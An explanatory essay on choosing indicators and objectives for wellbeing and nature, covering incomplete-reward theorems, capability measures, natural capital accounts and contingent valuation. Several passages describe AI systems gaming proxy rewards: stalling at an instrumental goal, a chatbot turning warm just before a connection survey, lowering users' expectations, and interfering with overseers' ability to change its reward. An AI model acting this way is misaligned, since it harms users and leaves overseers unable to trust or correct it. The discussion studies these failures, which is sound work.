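Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the wellbeing of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents with the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The designer rewards only A + B, which leaves out diversity and, as in the UK accounts, the attribute that is hardest to measure.

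The starting amounts in the next table are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The site starts with low revenue and engagement and high diversity and wellbeing. A and B then rise together while C and D fall together.

| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Reward (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early gains | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
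| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the reward works well. Because the budget depends on the squares of the attributes, taking a little from an attribute at 7 allows about seven times as much to be added to one at 1. When all the attributes reach 5, the exchange is one for one, and after that the site loses more than it gains. The final stretch is the most wasteful, because the robot gives up the last 2 units of C and D combined for only 0.14 of extra reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot utility for every possible pair of rewarded attributes, and it eventually falls below its starting level each time, so choosing a better pair would only postpone the loss.

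The example also shows why Theorem 2 needs a low minimum. If C and D could never fall below 1, the site would end no worse than it began. Their minimum here is zero, so the loss stops at 14.1. Real losses usually have a limit too, such as when a country has no marsh left to lose, but a loss that reaches its limit can still be serious.

A designer can create such a minimum deliberately by adding floors. If C and D may not drop below 4, the robot stops with A and B at about 5.83 and utility at 19.7, close to the best possible. Floors don't have to be exact to provide most of this benefit, though floors of 7 would have prevented any improvement. But a designer can only set a floor for an attribute they have noticed. If the designer sets a floor for diversity (C) but forgets community wellbeing (D), the robot leaves C at 4, takes D down to zero and raises A and B to about 6.48. Utility is then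 17.0, higher than at the start, so a designer who looked only at the total would call this a success.

### How far the assumptions hold

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove theorems about a model and do not train a system. How much a developer can learn from the theorems depends on whether real goods behave like the model's attributes.

Some goods support each other. Suppose a program manages a 10-hectare farm, leaves *h* hectares as wildflowers for pollinating insects and plants the rest with apple trees, and each hectare of trees yields 2 + *h* tonnes. Without flowers the farm produces 20 tonnes, and with 4 hectares of flowers it produces 6 × 6 = 36. A program rewarded only for apples keeps the 4 hectares. The proof of Theorem 1 fails here because destroying more flowers would not free anything useful. But the program still keeps only 4 hectares if the neighbours would like 6, and it may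 remove all the flowers if it can hire beehives cheaply. A more capable program is more likely to find such a substitute.

Other omitted goods do not compete with the reward. A program that sets traffic lights gains nothing by damaging a marsh outside the city. Sometimes a single action even serves both goods, as when street trees planted to cool a road also muffle its noise. Competition is much harder to avoid in a person's life, because nearly everything people value takes time and attention, and an hour with a chatbot takes time from other things. A wellbeing objective that leaves out friendship therefore fits the model better than the traffic-light program does.

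The theorems also assume that the robot increases the reward as far as possible, which real systems seldom do. In the four-attribute example, a weak optimiser that stopped before A and B reached 7 would leave the designer better off than at the start. This probably explains why many crude metrics do good for a while. But the reward keeps rising smoothly past the best point, so the designer can't tell from the score when to stop. Good results from a weak system are also poor evidence about a stronger one with the same reward, since the stronger system increases that reward further.

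Finally, the model has one human whose preferences are known and fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences, irrational choices and disagreements between people to later work. Those are large omissions for a schema that covers a whole town.

### Changing the reward as the world changes

The most direct remedy is to forbid the robot to affect anything outside its reward. Every gain in reward is then a real gain in utility. But in the four-attribute example, this rule would freeze C and D at 7. A and B already use all the remaining budget, so the robot could improve nothing. The rule is also hard to carry out, since the robot would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has named.

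Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other approach is to let the human inspect the world at regular intervals and then keep the reward, replace it or switch the robot off. Inspection alone is not enough, because a careless robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first inspection. The only strategy with no risk of loss is then to switch the robot off immediately. They therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as raising the reward requires.

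With an efficient robot, the human should reward whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources used, or (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ). In the example it equals 1 ÷ (2*s*ᵢ), so the scarcest attributes have the highest sensitivity. At the start, A and B have a sensitivity of 1/2 and C and D have 1/14, so the human should reward A + B. Theorem 3 shows that such a reward guarantees improvement as long as the world stays close enough to its state when the human chose the reward. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the human should stop the robot.

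If the human only updates the reward, progress can stop short of the best state. Suppose A, B and C all stand at 1 and D at 9.85, which gives a utility of 12.8. Three attributes are equally scarce, and a reward for A + B might lead the robot to take from C instead of D. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining the two remedies. At each step the human rewards only the scarcest attribute and the most plentiful one, and the robot holds the others still. Rewarding A + D brings both to 7 and utility to 16. Rewarding A + B then brings both to 5 and utility to 18, and rewarding C + D brings both to 5 and utility to 20. They prove that this procedure approaches the best state whenever returns diminish in the usual way. It needs both a robot that can leave things alone and a human who keeps watching.

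The robot can work with a reward that lists only two attributes, but the human in this procedure has to know how scarce every attribute is, including those not in the current reward. The guarantee also fails if the robot can change the world faster than people can respond, or if it can interfere with their ability to change its reward. The UK accounts appear about two years after the year they describe. If an agent managed land under a reward revised from those accounts, it could drain marshes for two years before the accounts showed the loss, and they would never show the loss of the marshes' flood protection.

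## Choosing indicators: means, achievements or freedoms

A list of dimensions, even a complete one, does not affect a score until its author chooses an indicator for each dimension. For health, the author could measure resources, such as the number of clinics; achievements, such as how long people live; or freedoms, such as whether people could get care if they fell ill. The author could also ask people how satisfied they are with their health.

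Indicators of means, achievements and freedoms can give different results for the same place. Suppose a town's only clinic opens on weekdays from nine to five, and a farm worker would lose a day's pay by going. A count of clinics would not show this problem. Life expectancy may suffer, but the figures will take years to reflect it. Asking the worker about his freedom to get care would reveal the problem now, while asking how satisfied he is might not if he has never known anything better.

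### Resources and satisfaction

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) directed his objection to resource measures at the philosopher John Rawls, whose "primary goods" include rights and opportunities as well as income. Lundgard (2020) explains in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* that adding resources to the list does not answer the objection, because people differ in what they can do with any given resource.

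London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, write this conversion as *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*). Here *x* is a person's resources, *s* the conditions of their society, *c* their own characteristics and *f* the way they use the resources. The result, *b*, is the set of functionings they achieve. Their freedom consists of every *b* they could reach by choosing other resources or using them differently. A two-storey house, for example, gives safe shelter to someone with strong legs. If their legs weaken, *x* stays the same but *b* gets worse, so a resource indicator, which measures only *x*, would miss the change.

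What people can do with a resource also depends on their surroundings. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) gives the example of a bicycle, which greatly widens what people can do in the Netherlands but not in a desert. Similarly, counting the pupils with access to an AI tutor does not show which of them have a quiet place to use it.

Resources have the advantage that outsiders can check them. Rawls's goods also include freedom itself, as the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in *freer than others* in the London Review of Books, so calling them all means is too simple.

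Sen objected to using satisfaction as an indicator because people adapt to hardship, and Indian health surveys illustrate the problem. Richer Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, according to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, although data on deaths and life expectancy suggest that richer Indians are healthier. Kerala, where people live longer than in most of India, has the highest rate of reported illness. In 2014 the rate was 370 per thousand people, compared with 106 nationally, according to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*.

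Adaptation is only one possible explanation. Kerala's population is older, and people who rarely see a doctor may not know that they are ill. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's reports of illness with their own medical test results and found that the reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. They also note that people's ratings of their overall health reliably predict mortality, so self-reports are still useful.

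*Can capabilities be self-reported?* (Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues, 2013) describes a clearer case of adaptation, from a British study in which people thought aloud as they filled in questionnaires. One 77-year-old compared themselves with others and then reported no problems with walking, despite having to sit down for five minutes every half hour. An AI system rewarded for reported satisfaction could increase its reward by lowering people's expectations.

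### What achievements leave out

Achievements avoid both problems, since they concern people's actual lives and outsiders can often verify them. But an indicator of achievement cannot distinguish fasting from starving. Similarly, one patient may decline chemotherapy to spend the last months at home while another cannot afford it, and life expectancy counts both deaths the same way. An AI system rewarded for years of life would have a reason to pressure the first patient into treatment.

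Choice matters much less for some achievements than for others. Almost nobody chooses to have malaria or to lose a child, so infection and child mortality rates are nearly as informative as a measure of freedom would be. Achievements are a less reliable guide to freedom in work, leisure, religion and friendship, where people with the same options want different things.

Freedom is harder to observe because it includes options that people turned down, and asking them directly may not help. *Do capability and functioning differ?* (Al-Janabi, 2017) reports other researchers' doubts that people know what they are capable of, and their concern that any fixed set of headings restricts what people might wish to choose. Researchers have therefore usually measured achievements as a proxy for freedom. *Effectiveness of the capability approach in rehabilitation for persons with neuromuscular diseases*,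 a recent trial, also used this proxy because the researchers found no measure of all possible capabilities. Patients rated how well they performed three to five daily activities of their own choosing.

### ICECAP-A, a questionnaire about what people can do

ICECAP-A is a short questionnaire that asks adults directly about their capabilities. *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A* reports that the questionnaire's designers interviewed 36 members of the British public about what mattered in their lives, settled on five attributes, and tested the wording in 18 more interviews. For each attribute, people choose one of four statements. The statements for attachment range from "I can have a lot of love, friendship and support" to being unable to have any.

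The score is the sum of five values, one for each answer.

| Attribute | What the person is able to do | Lowest answer | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Feel settled and secure | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.222 |
| Attachment | Have love, friendship and support | −0.024 | 0.096 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| Autonomy | Be independent | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Achievement | Achieve and progress | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
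| Enjoyment | Have enjoyment and pleasure | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, obtained these values from 413 British adults. Each person saw 16 imaginary lives, each described by one statement per attribute, and picked the best and worst thing about each life. For instance, an imaginary person might be completely independent but have little love. Statements often picked as best received high values, and those often picked as worst received low ones. The researchers then rescaled the values so that the five highest answers add up to 1 and the five lowest add up to 0, which represents having no capability rather than being dead.

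Gains at the bottom count for more. Moving from no love, friendship and support to a little adds 0.120, while moving from quite a lot to a lot adds only 0.039.

The values are averages over people who disagreed. The statistical model divided the respondents into 216 who cared most about attachment and 197 who cared most about stability, with autonomy close behind. Lonelier people put less weight on attachment. The survey could not show which came first, but if loneliness led them to value company less, adaptation has affected the weights as well as the answers.

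Flynn and colleagues advise other countries to estimate their own values. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*, a Chinese study, used the British values because no Chinese ones existed. The Chinese questionnaire also replaces love and friendship with "kindness", so the study scored answers about kindness using the values British people gave to love and friendship.

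### Does ICECAP-A measure freedom?

*An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* (Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested the questionnaire using 418 interviews from the same survey. The researchers predicted 97 links between people's answers and their circumstances, and found 67 of them. People with jobs, for example, reported more stability, and people who had trouble washing or dressing reported less autonomy. The researchers found no reliable link between people's answers and recent bereavement or local crime.

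These results suggest that ICECAP-A measures something about how well people live, but a questionnaire about achievements might have produced similar results. Al-Janabi and colleagues therefore also asked people how often they could do the things they wanted to do. The answers correlated 0.54 with ICECAP-A scores, 0.44 with scores on the standard health questionnaire EQ-5D, and 0.30 with happiness. ICECAP-A had the higher correlation in all six comparisons of this kind, which used three questions about freedom, but only its lead over happiness on the question above was statistically clear. The evidence that ICECAP-A captures freedom in particular is therefore weak.

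The think-aloud study helps explain why. Its 34 participants gave 170 answers to ICECAP-A, and the researchers judged that only 6 contained an error and 10 more involved a struggle. But many participants read the questions as asking what they already had or did. One man wondered whether "can have" love meant that he was worthy of it, then answered according to how much he had. Others took "can" to refer to their future potential, which would tend to raise their scores. *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population* (Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues, 2014) reports that when people completed the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, their answers were moderately consistent, though somewhat less so than their answers about health.

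In the most direct test, Al-Janabi put questions about capability (what people are able to do) and functioning (what they actually do) side by side, and 943 relatives of people who had had meningitis answered. People reported the same level for both in 86 per cent of the paired answers. They reported higher capability in 12 per cent and higher functioning in the other 2 per cent, which is contradictory because people can't do more than they are able to do. Still, about a third of those who answered every question reported at least one area in which they could do more than they did, most often achievement.

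Carers were more likely than others to report that they could achieve more than they did. Sen's distinction between fasting and starving depends on the reason for this gap, which Al-Janabi did not ask about. Some carers may have chosen to give up a career, which resembles fasting. Others may have meant that they could have a career if someone else took over the caring, which is closer to starving, but the gap looks the same in both cases.

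The choice of measure could still affect budgets. In this survey, people with degrees reported higher capabilities than those without but very similar functionings, whereas functioning varied more with health. A government might therefore spend more on schools if it wanted to raise capability and more on hospitals if it wanted to raise functioning. Al-Janabi warns that graduates may simply have been better at telling the two questions apart.

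### When a system stops at the means

Many of the conditions in a flourishing schema are means, such as clinics and income, which people want mostly for what they lead to. ICECAP-A leaves out income and health because its designers regard them as things that determine capability, according to *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing*. Including means is risky when the schema becomes an objective, because a system rewarded for reaching a means may have no reason to go further.

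Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how small a reward can cause this. Their example has three states:

- The common state gives a reward of 0 per step. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The instrumental goal, which comes next, gives −1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal gives a large reward, *M*, after which the agent returns to the common state.

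The designer wants the highest average reward per step, and the agent achieves it by always moving on. Suppose ε is 1/100 and *M* is 100. A full circuit then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns a reward of 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step.

Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5, a twentieth of *M*. A circuit earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises this reward therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any reward above about 0.99 for the instrumental goal has the same effect, even though the terminal goal is worth a hundred times as much.

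Marklund and colleagues also prove a more general result about this example. Let *r* be the true reward for being in a state, and let *V* be the state's value, meaning the reward an ideal agent could expect from there onwards, compared with its long-run average. If the mistaken reward is a mixture (1 − β)*r* + β*V*, then for any fixed β above zero the agent ends up with −1 per step, provided *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

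Developers can reward means without intending to. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A common method of learning rewards from choices assumes that people pick whatever is more rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people comparing single steps also consider where each step leads, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward.

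Something similar happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask these patients to resist washing their hands for about a minute, then for longer. If the system's reward is based on professionals' judgements of therapy transcripts, it will probably earn some reward for short periods of resistance. The reward stops when a cured patient leaves, so the system may earn the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The provider would probably notice and correct this, but the system might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

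The theorem covers only the three-state example, but it points to two features that an author can look for in a schema. One is an end that people cannot reach often, such as recovering from an illness or learning to read. The other is a step towards it that is easy to repeat but does little good in itself, such as a counselling session or a practice test. Clean air poses less of a problem, because people benefit from breathing it every day, so a system that kept providing it would not be stuck repeating a step that does little good.

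A method that Ng and colleagues published in 1999 removes the incentive to stop halfway. It adds reward for each step an agent takes towards the goal and subtracts the same amount for each step back, so the agent gains nothing extra by standing still or going in circles. The goal still needs its own reward, so whoever writes the objective has to measure recovery as well as sessions.

### Indicators that rise when life gets worse

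Some indicators mislead even before anyone optimises them. The Office for National Statistics values the cooling that parks, lakes and other natural spaces provide in British towns by estimating the productivity losses and air-conditioning costs they avoid on days of 28°C or more. This value fell from £1,016 million in 2023 to £486 million in 2024, partly because there were fewer hot days. But there were nearly twice as many hot days in 2015–2024 as in the decade before, which tends to raise the value even if nobody plants more trees.

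The calculation is reasonable for its purpose, since shade saves more money in a hot year. But the result combines how much cooling nature provides with how much people need it, so someone who read it as a measure of wellbeing would judge the hotter year to be better.

The value also depends on local economic output, because heat costs more where people produce more. In 2024 the value was highest in Westminster, in central London, and lowest in rural West Devon. Suppose two towns have the same trees and hot days, but one produces five times as much. Its trees would be worth roughly five times as much in the accounts, even though the heat may be more dangerous in the poorer town, where fewer people can afford air conditioning. A program rewarded on this value would plant its next tree in the richer town. Measuring the cooling in degrees, as the EU's accounts do, gives a result that doesn't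 depend on output.

The use of support services is ambiguous for a different reason. Al-Janabi and colleagues expected people with a recent hospital appointment to report lower capability, but found only two of the eight links they had predicted. They suggest that two effects may obscure each other. People who need care fare worse than people who don't, but those who receive it fare better than those with the same need who go without. A rise in counselling appointments could therefore mean that more people are in distress or that more of those in distress are getting help.

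Sickness absence has the same problem. It rises when a workplace makes people ill, but also when an employer introduces sick pay and people with flu can afford to stay at home. An author can separate these causes by measuring need and access directly, for example by asking how many people were ill and what share of them could take time off.

### Checking a candidate indicator

An author can test an indicator on paper before using it. They can imagine a specific harm, such as a heatwave or a redundancy, and work out which way the indicator would move. They can also imagine the same improvement in a rich place and a poor one and compare how much each adds to the indicator. They can then look for a way to raise the indicator without making anyone's life better, such as building a clinic that nobody can reach or repeating a one-minute exercise.

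Laukkonen and colleagues suggest a user's sense of connection to others as one short-term proxy. If a lonely man gives up his weekly football evening to talk to a chatbot, his sense of connection might rise for a while as his friendships weaken, so the indicator can move in the wrong direction. It handles differences in wealth better, because it weights rich and poor users' answers equally, but it leaves out people who cannot afford the product. The chatbot could also raise the score by being especially warm just before the user is asked about connection.

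It might be better to ask how many people the man could call on for help in the middle of the night. The number should fall if he loses touch with his friends, and compliments would do less to raise it. He might still count friends who would not come, and the question would have to explicitly exclude the chatbot.

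## Pricing goods that have no market

Indicators come in different units. A council may know how many degrees a park cools its neighbourhood and how many people visit, but still not know whether the park does more good than a car park would. Economists usually convert everything into money, which requires estimating a price for services, such as shade, that nobody sells.

The SEEA EA manual ranks the methods for pricing goods that have no market. A price that someone pays for the service comes first, followed by a price from a similar market, a price contained in the sale of something else, and then related spending. Estimates of what people would spend in hypothetical circumstances rank near the bottom. Ferrini, Reas and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Methods for Water Ecosystem Services for SEEA EA*, reviewed 33 studies of freshwater and found the top two options almost unusable. None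 of the studies took a price from a similar market, and those that reported a direct price had usually included the cost of pipes and labour. About 57 per cent relied on the cost of replacing a service or of the damage it prevents, which the manual ranks low.

### Borrowing prices from other markets

The replacement cost method values an ecosystem service at the price of a human-made substitute. *Putting a price on nature*, by Ferrini, Reas and colleagues, gives the example of a desalination plant that would supply water if an ecosystem no longer could. The method is valid only if the substitute does the same job, nothing cheaper would do, and people would be willing to pay for the substitute. Suppose a plant to replace a river's water would cost £5 million a year, but the water company could save as much water by mending leaks for £2 million a year. By this method, the river's water is then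 worth at most £2 million a year.

Analysts can also estimate the value of nature from house prices. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses a statistical model to predict the price of each home twice, once as it is and once with no gardens, green space or water within 500 metres. The difference is the value of nature to that home, according to ONS's *UK natural capital accounts quality and methods guide* (2026), although the model can't separate the value of the view from the value of having somewhere to walk. The result also depends on how expensive the homes are. If a park adds 2 per cent to nearby prices, it adds £4,000 to a £200,000 home and £16,000 to an £800,000 one.

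When nobody has studied a place, analysts may use benefit transfer, which applies a value estimated somewhere else. Suppose households near one lake would each pay £20 a year for cleaner water, and an analyst wants a figure for a lake in a region with half the income. A common adjustment is *V*₂ = *V*₁ × (*Y*₂/*Y*₁)^*e*, where *V* is the value per household, *Y* is income and *e* is how strongly willingness to pay rises with income. With *e* = 1, cleaner water at the second lake is worth £10 a year per household, and with *e* = 0.5 it is worth about £14. Neither figure reflects whether the second lake is the only one in the region or one of ten. Ferrini and colleagues report that the validity of such transfers is still under investigation. They also ask why the manual ranks a price from a similar market so much higher than a transferred value, since both use the same principle.

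### What a visit costs and what it is worth

The travel cost method values places that charge no entry fee by using what people spend to reach them. Suppose two villages, each with 1,000 residents, lie at different distances from a wood. Residents of the near village pay £2 per visit in fares and make 800 visits a year. Residents of the far village pay £6 and make 400. If the villages are otherwise alike, each extra pound in fares reduces visits by 100 a year, so nobody would come at £10. From this the analyst can draw a demand curve, which shows how much more than their fares people would have paid.

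| Village | Cost per visit | Visits | Spending | Extra they would have paid | Welfare value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | £2 | 800 | £1,600 | £3,200 | £4,800 |
| Far | £6 | 400 | £2,400 | £800 | £3,200 |
| Total | | 1,200 | £4,000 | £4,000 | £8,000 |

Spending is the exchange value in this example. Economists call the extra amount consumer surplus, and the welfare value is spending plus consumer surplus. For the near village, the surplus in the table is the area of a triangle: (£10 − £2) × 800 ÷ 2 = £3,200.

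The two measures rank the villages differently by how much they get from the wood, and they can also move in opposite directions. If a new bus route cut the far village's fare to £2, its residents would make 800 visits and spend £1,600 instead of £2,400. The exchange value would fall by £800 while their surplus rose by £2,400, so a program rewarded for exchange value would have an incentive to cancel the route.

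ONS bases its recreation and tourism figure on what visitors spend, including fares, parking and admission. It acknowledges that this underestimates the value of visits, since many people walk to a local park and spend nothing, though its estimates from house prices and health capture some of the missing value. ONS has good reason to leave out consumer surplus, because national accounts also leave it out for goods and services such as bread and haircuts. Including it only for woods would make them look more valuable than other things in the accounts just because they were measured differently.

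Consumer surplus is only part of the difference between a price and social value. A landowner who sells a tree for timber receives nothing for the cooling that the neighbours lose. In *Accounting for Missing Capitals*, Coyle and Wdowin (2025) use "shadow price" for a value that includes such effects on other people and "exchange value" for one that excludes them. They warn that analysts sometimes estimate both with the same methods and then compare the results as if they measured one thing.

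### Why British water had a negative value

In the UK accounts, the public water supply had a negative value in 2023. The Office for National Statistics values it by resource rent, the income attributed to nature after all of a business's other costs are subtracted. Statisticians subtract operating costs, such as materials and wages, from the industry's sales to get a gross surplus, then adjust that surplus for taxes and subsidies specific to extraction. Finally, they subtract the wear on pipes and treatment works and the return investors could have earned on the same capital elsewhere.

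The next table applies these steps to an imaginary water company with £600 million of capital and no special taxes or subsidies. The columns differ only in the rate of return.

| £ million a year | Return of 1% | Return of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Operating costs | −60 | −60 |
| Wear on pipes and plant | −20 | −20 |
| Return on capital | −6 | −24 |
| Resource rent | 14 | −4 |

The rent turns negative once the rate passes 3.3 per cent. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) sets this rate at the yield on ten-year government bonds, which averaged less than 1 per cent in 2021 and about 4 per cent in 2023. The ONS attributes the negative value to this increase in the cost of capital. Bond yields are lower than the returns investors expect in some markets, so a commercial rate would have reduced the value further.

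Interest rates only partly explain the result, because water companies take water from rivers for free and a regulator limits what they can charge. If the regulator let the imaginary company raise its bills by 10 per cent and customers used the same amount, the rent in the right-hand column would rise from −£4 million to £6 million, with no change in the river. The data also cover the whole business of collecting, treating and supplying water, so the result partly reflects how profitable that business is.

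Other calculations give very different values for water. The previous edition of the UK accounts valued it as an asset at £141 billion, according to the trade-press article *ONS publishes the UK natural capital accounts for 2024* (2024). ONS changed how it calculates the return on capital for the 2025 edition and advises against comparing editions, so the two figures can't show a trend. United Utilities' *corporate natural capital account* gives the water supply from one English company's land a gross value of £6.3 billion over 60 years. ONS is considering other methods for water. It has quoted advice from Obst, Hein and Edens (2015) that resource rent is inappropriate where the market doesn't allow a reasonable price, and that replacement cost may be needed instead.

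### What divides the statisticians

Results like this help explain why the UN Statistical Commission did not make the valuation chapters a standard. The chapters were still not a standard in June 2025, when Ferrini and colleagues published their review. In *Beyond valuation. Monetary aggregates for the SEEA-EA*, Femia (2020) describes a split in the profession. Supporters of valuation argue that finance ministries, central banks and investors consider only monetary values, so nature will continue to be neglected unless it has a price. They add that if statisticians don't set rules for pricing nature, everyone will price it in whatever way suits them.

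Femia opposes the manual's method, arguing that an exchange value needs an exchange. A forest doesn't sell anything, so the nearest legitimate idea is the rent its owner could collect. Visitors' fares and the cost of repairing flood damage are real and useful figures, but calling them prices of ecosystem services hides what they are. Rent is also limited, because it shows who receives income but doesn't show how much the economy depends on nature. In the water example, a country without water would lose far more than a few million pounds of rent.

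Femia would publish each figure under its own name, such as what visitors spent or what repairs would cost. This is good advice for anyone writing a schema for people, because readers can then see that the figures should not be added up.

### A price for all the world's ecosystems

In *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital* (1997), the ecological economist Robert Costanza and colleagues made the most famous attempt to add up these values. They collected estimates for 17 services in 16 types of environment, worked out a value per hectare for each, and multiplied it by the environment's total area worldwide, which is benefit transfer on a global scale. They estimated a total of between $16 trillion and $54 trillion a year, with an average of $33 trillion, when the world economy's yearly output was about $18 trillion.

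The economist Michael Toman criticized the figure of $33 trillion a year for the world's ecosystem services in a 1998 paper, *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital*. Economic values compare two specified situations, such as a coast with and without a particular marsh. Valuing all ecosystems at once would mean comparing the world with a planet that had no functioning ecosystems, where nobody would be alive to pay or be paid. Toman called the figure "a serious underestimate of infinity". It also doesn't help with any real decision, since no government is choosing whether to keep the biosphere. Other economists objected that people could not pay $33 trillion a year out of a total income of $18 trillion.

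Costanza and colleagues answered that they had multiplied quantities by values for small changes, much as statisticians do when they calculate GDP, and had not tried to price the loss of all ecosystem services. They wanted to show that the value of these services is large compared with the economy. They also argued that societies already value ecosystems implicitly whenever they decide to build on one, and that it is better to do so openly. The comparison with GDP is fair but limited, because many people read $33 trillion as what nature is worth, while few read GDP as the price of saving the economy from destruction.

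The 2014 revision, *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services*, raised the total to $125 trillion a year, nearly three times the earlier estimate of $46 trillion in constant dollars. The total rose because newer studies gave higher values per hectare, even though coral reefs and wetlands shrank between 1997 and 2011. Had they kept their former areas, the new total would have been $145 trillion. The value of coral reefs went from about $8,000 to about $352,000 per hectare per year, largely because researchers had added studies of storm protection, erosion control and recreation. Anyone who used the total to measure nature's health would have seen a large gain during a period of loss. The 2014 paper itself describes such global estimates as having "no specific decision-making context".

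### Asking people what they would pay

Economists can't use fares and house prices to measure how much people care about places they will never visit. The UK government's *ENCA guidance* calls this benefit a non-use value. To estimate it, economists ask people what they would pay, a method known as contingent valuation.

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The state hired a team led by the economist Richard Carson to value the harm to Americans in general. Interviewers described a programme of escort ships that would prevent another such spill over the next ten years. They asked people whether they would vote for it if it cost their household a one-time tax, and varied the amount from person to person. The median household would pay about $31, which for some 91 million households comes to $2.8 billion. Exxon settled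 the governments' civil claims for $900 million in 1991 and also paid economists to test the method.

One of the resulting studies, by William Desvousges and colleagues, became the best-known evidence against contingent valuation. They asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. These answers implied that a household valued each bird at 4 cents in the first group and about a twentieth of a cent in the third. Critics concluded that people were expressing general concern for birds, or paying for the satisfaction of helping, and had not considered how many birds would be saved. Defenders pointed out that the questionnaire also gave the deaths as shares of the bird population, from "much less than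 1%" to "about 2%", so all three losses may have seemed small.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, so it asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could use surveys of what people would pay to prevent such damage. In 1993 the panel answered that a careful survey could provide a starting point for a court's assessment. Its conditions included in-person interviews, a yes-or-no vote at a stated cost, a reminder that paying would leave less money for other things, and a check that people would pay more to prevent greater harm.

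Economists continued to disagree. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), Jerry Hausman listed three persistent faults. People promise more than they actually pay; they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it; and their answers change too little with the amount on offer. Hausman argued that what people would pay for one marsh, plus what they would then pay for a second, should equal what they would pay for both together, so it was not enough for answers merely to rise with the amount. He preferred no number to one from a survey. In the same journal issue, Carson argued in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative when Prices Aren't Available* that most well-designed surveys do find higher payments for more of a good, and that leaving out non-use value amounts to setting it at zero. Both had been involved since the Alaskan case, Carson for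 the state and Hausman as editor of the Exxon-funded volume that contained the bird study.

In *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets* (2017), Bishop and colleagues surveyed households about the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill. They asked some what they would pay to prevent oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation, and others about a longer list that added dolphins, deep-water corals, young sea turtles and other wildlife. The average household would pay at least $136 for the shorter list and $153 for the longer one, and the higher figure gives a national total of $17.2 billion. Households were willing to pay more to prevent more harm, but it is hard to say whether $17 is the right amount for the added harms without an independent measure of their value. In the 2016 settlement, BP agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, which governments tied to restoration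 work, not to the survey.

These surveys are good evidence that people value places they will never see, but much weaker evidence of how much more they value 200,000 birds than 2,000, a comparison an optimising program would need.

### Life satisfaction as a currency

A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, measures benefits by life satisfaction instead of willingness to pay. One WELLBY is a change of one point, on a scale from 0 to 10, in one person's life satisfaction for one year. The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) prices it at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure is the £70,000 that the Treasury assigns to a year of life in full health, divided by the seven points of satisfaction it treats as equivalent to that year. The upper figure comes from studies of how much extra income it takes to raise satisfaction.

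If a befriending service raises the satisfaction of 200 lonely people by half a point for two years, it produces 200 × 0.5 × 2 = 200 WELLBYs, worth £2.6 million whatever those people earn. This is an advantage over house prices and willingness-to-pay surveys, which give more weight to the rich. But the method assumes that a rise from 2 to 3 is worth the same as one from 7 to 8, and it can understate the harm of hardship that people have adapted to. It also allows small gains in satisfaction to be traded against years of life. If a healthy year is worth seven points, raising 70 people by a tenth of a point for a year is worth as much as giving one person another healthy year to live.

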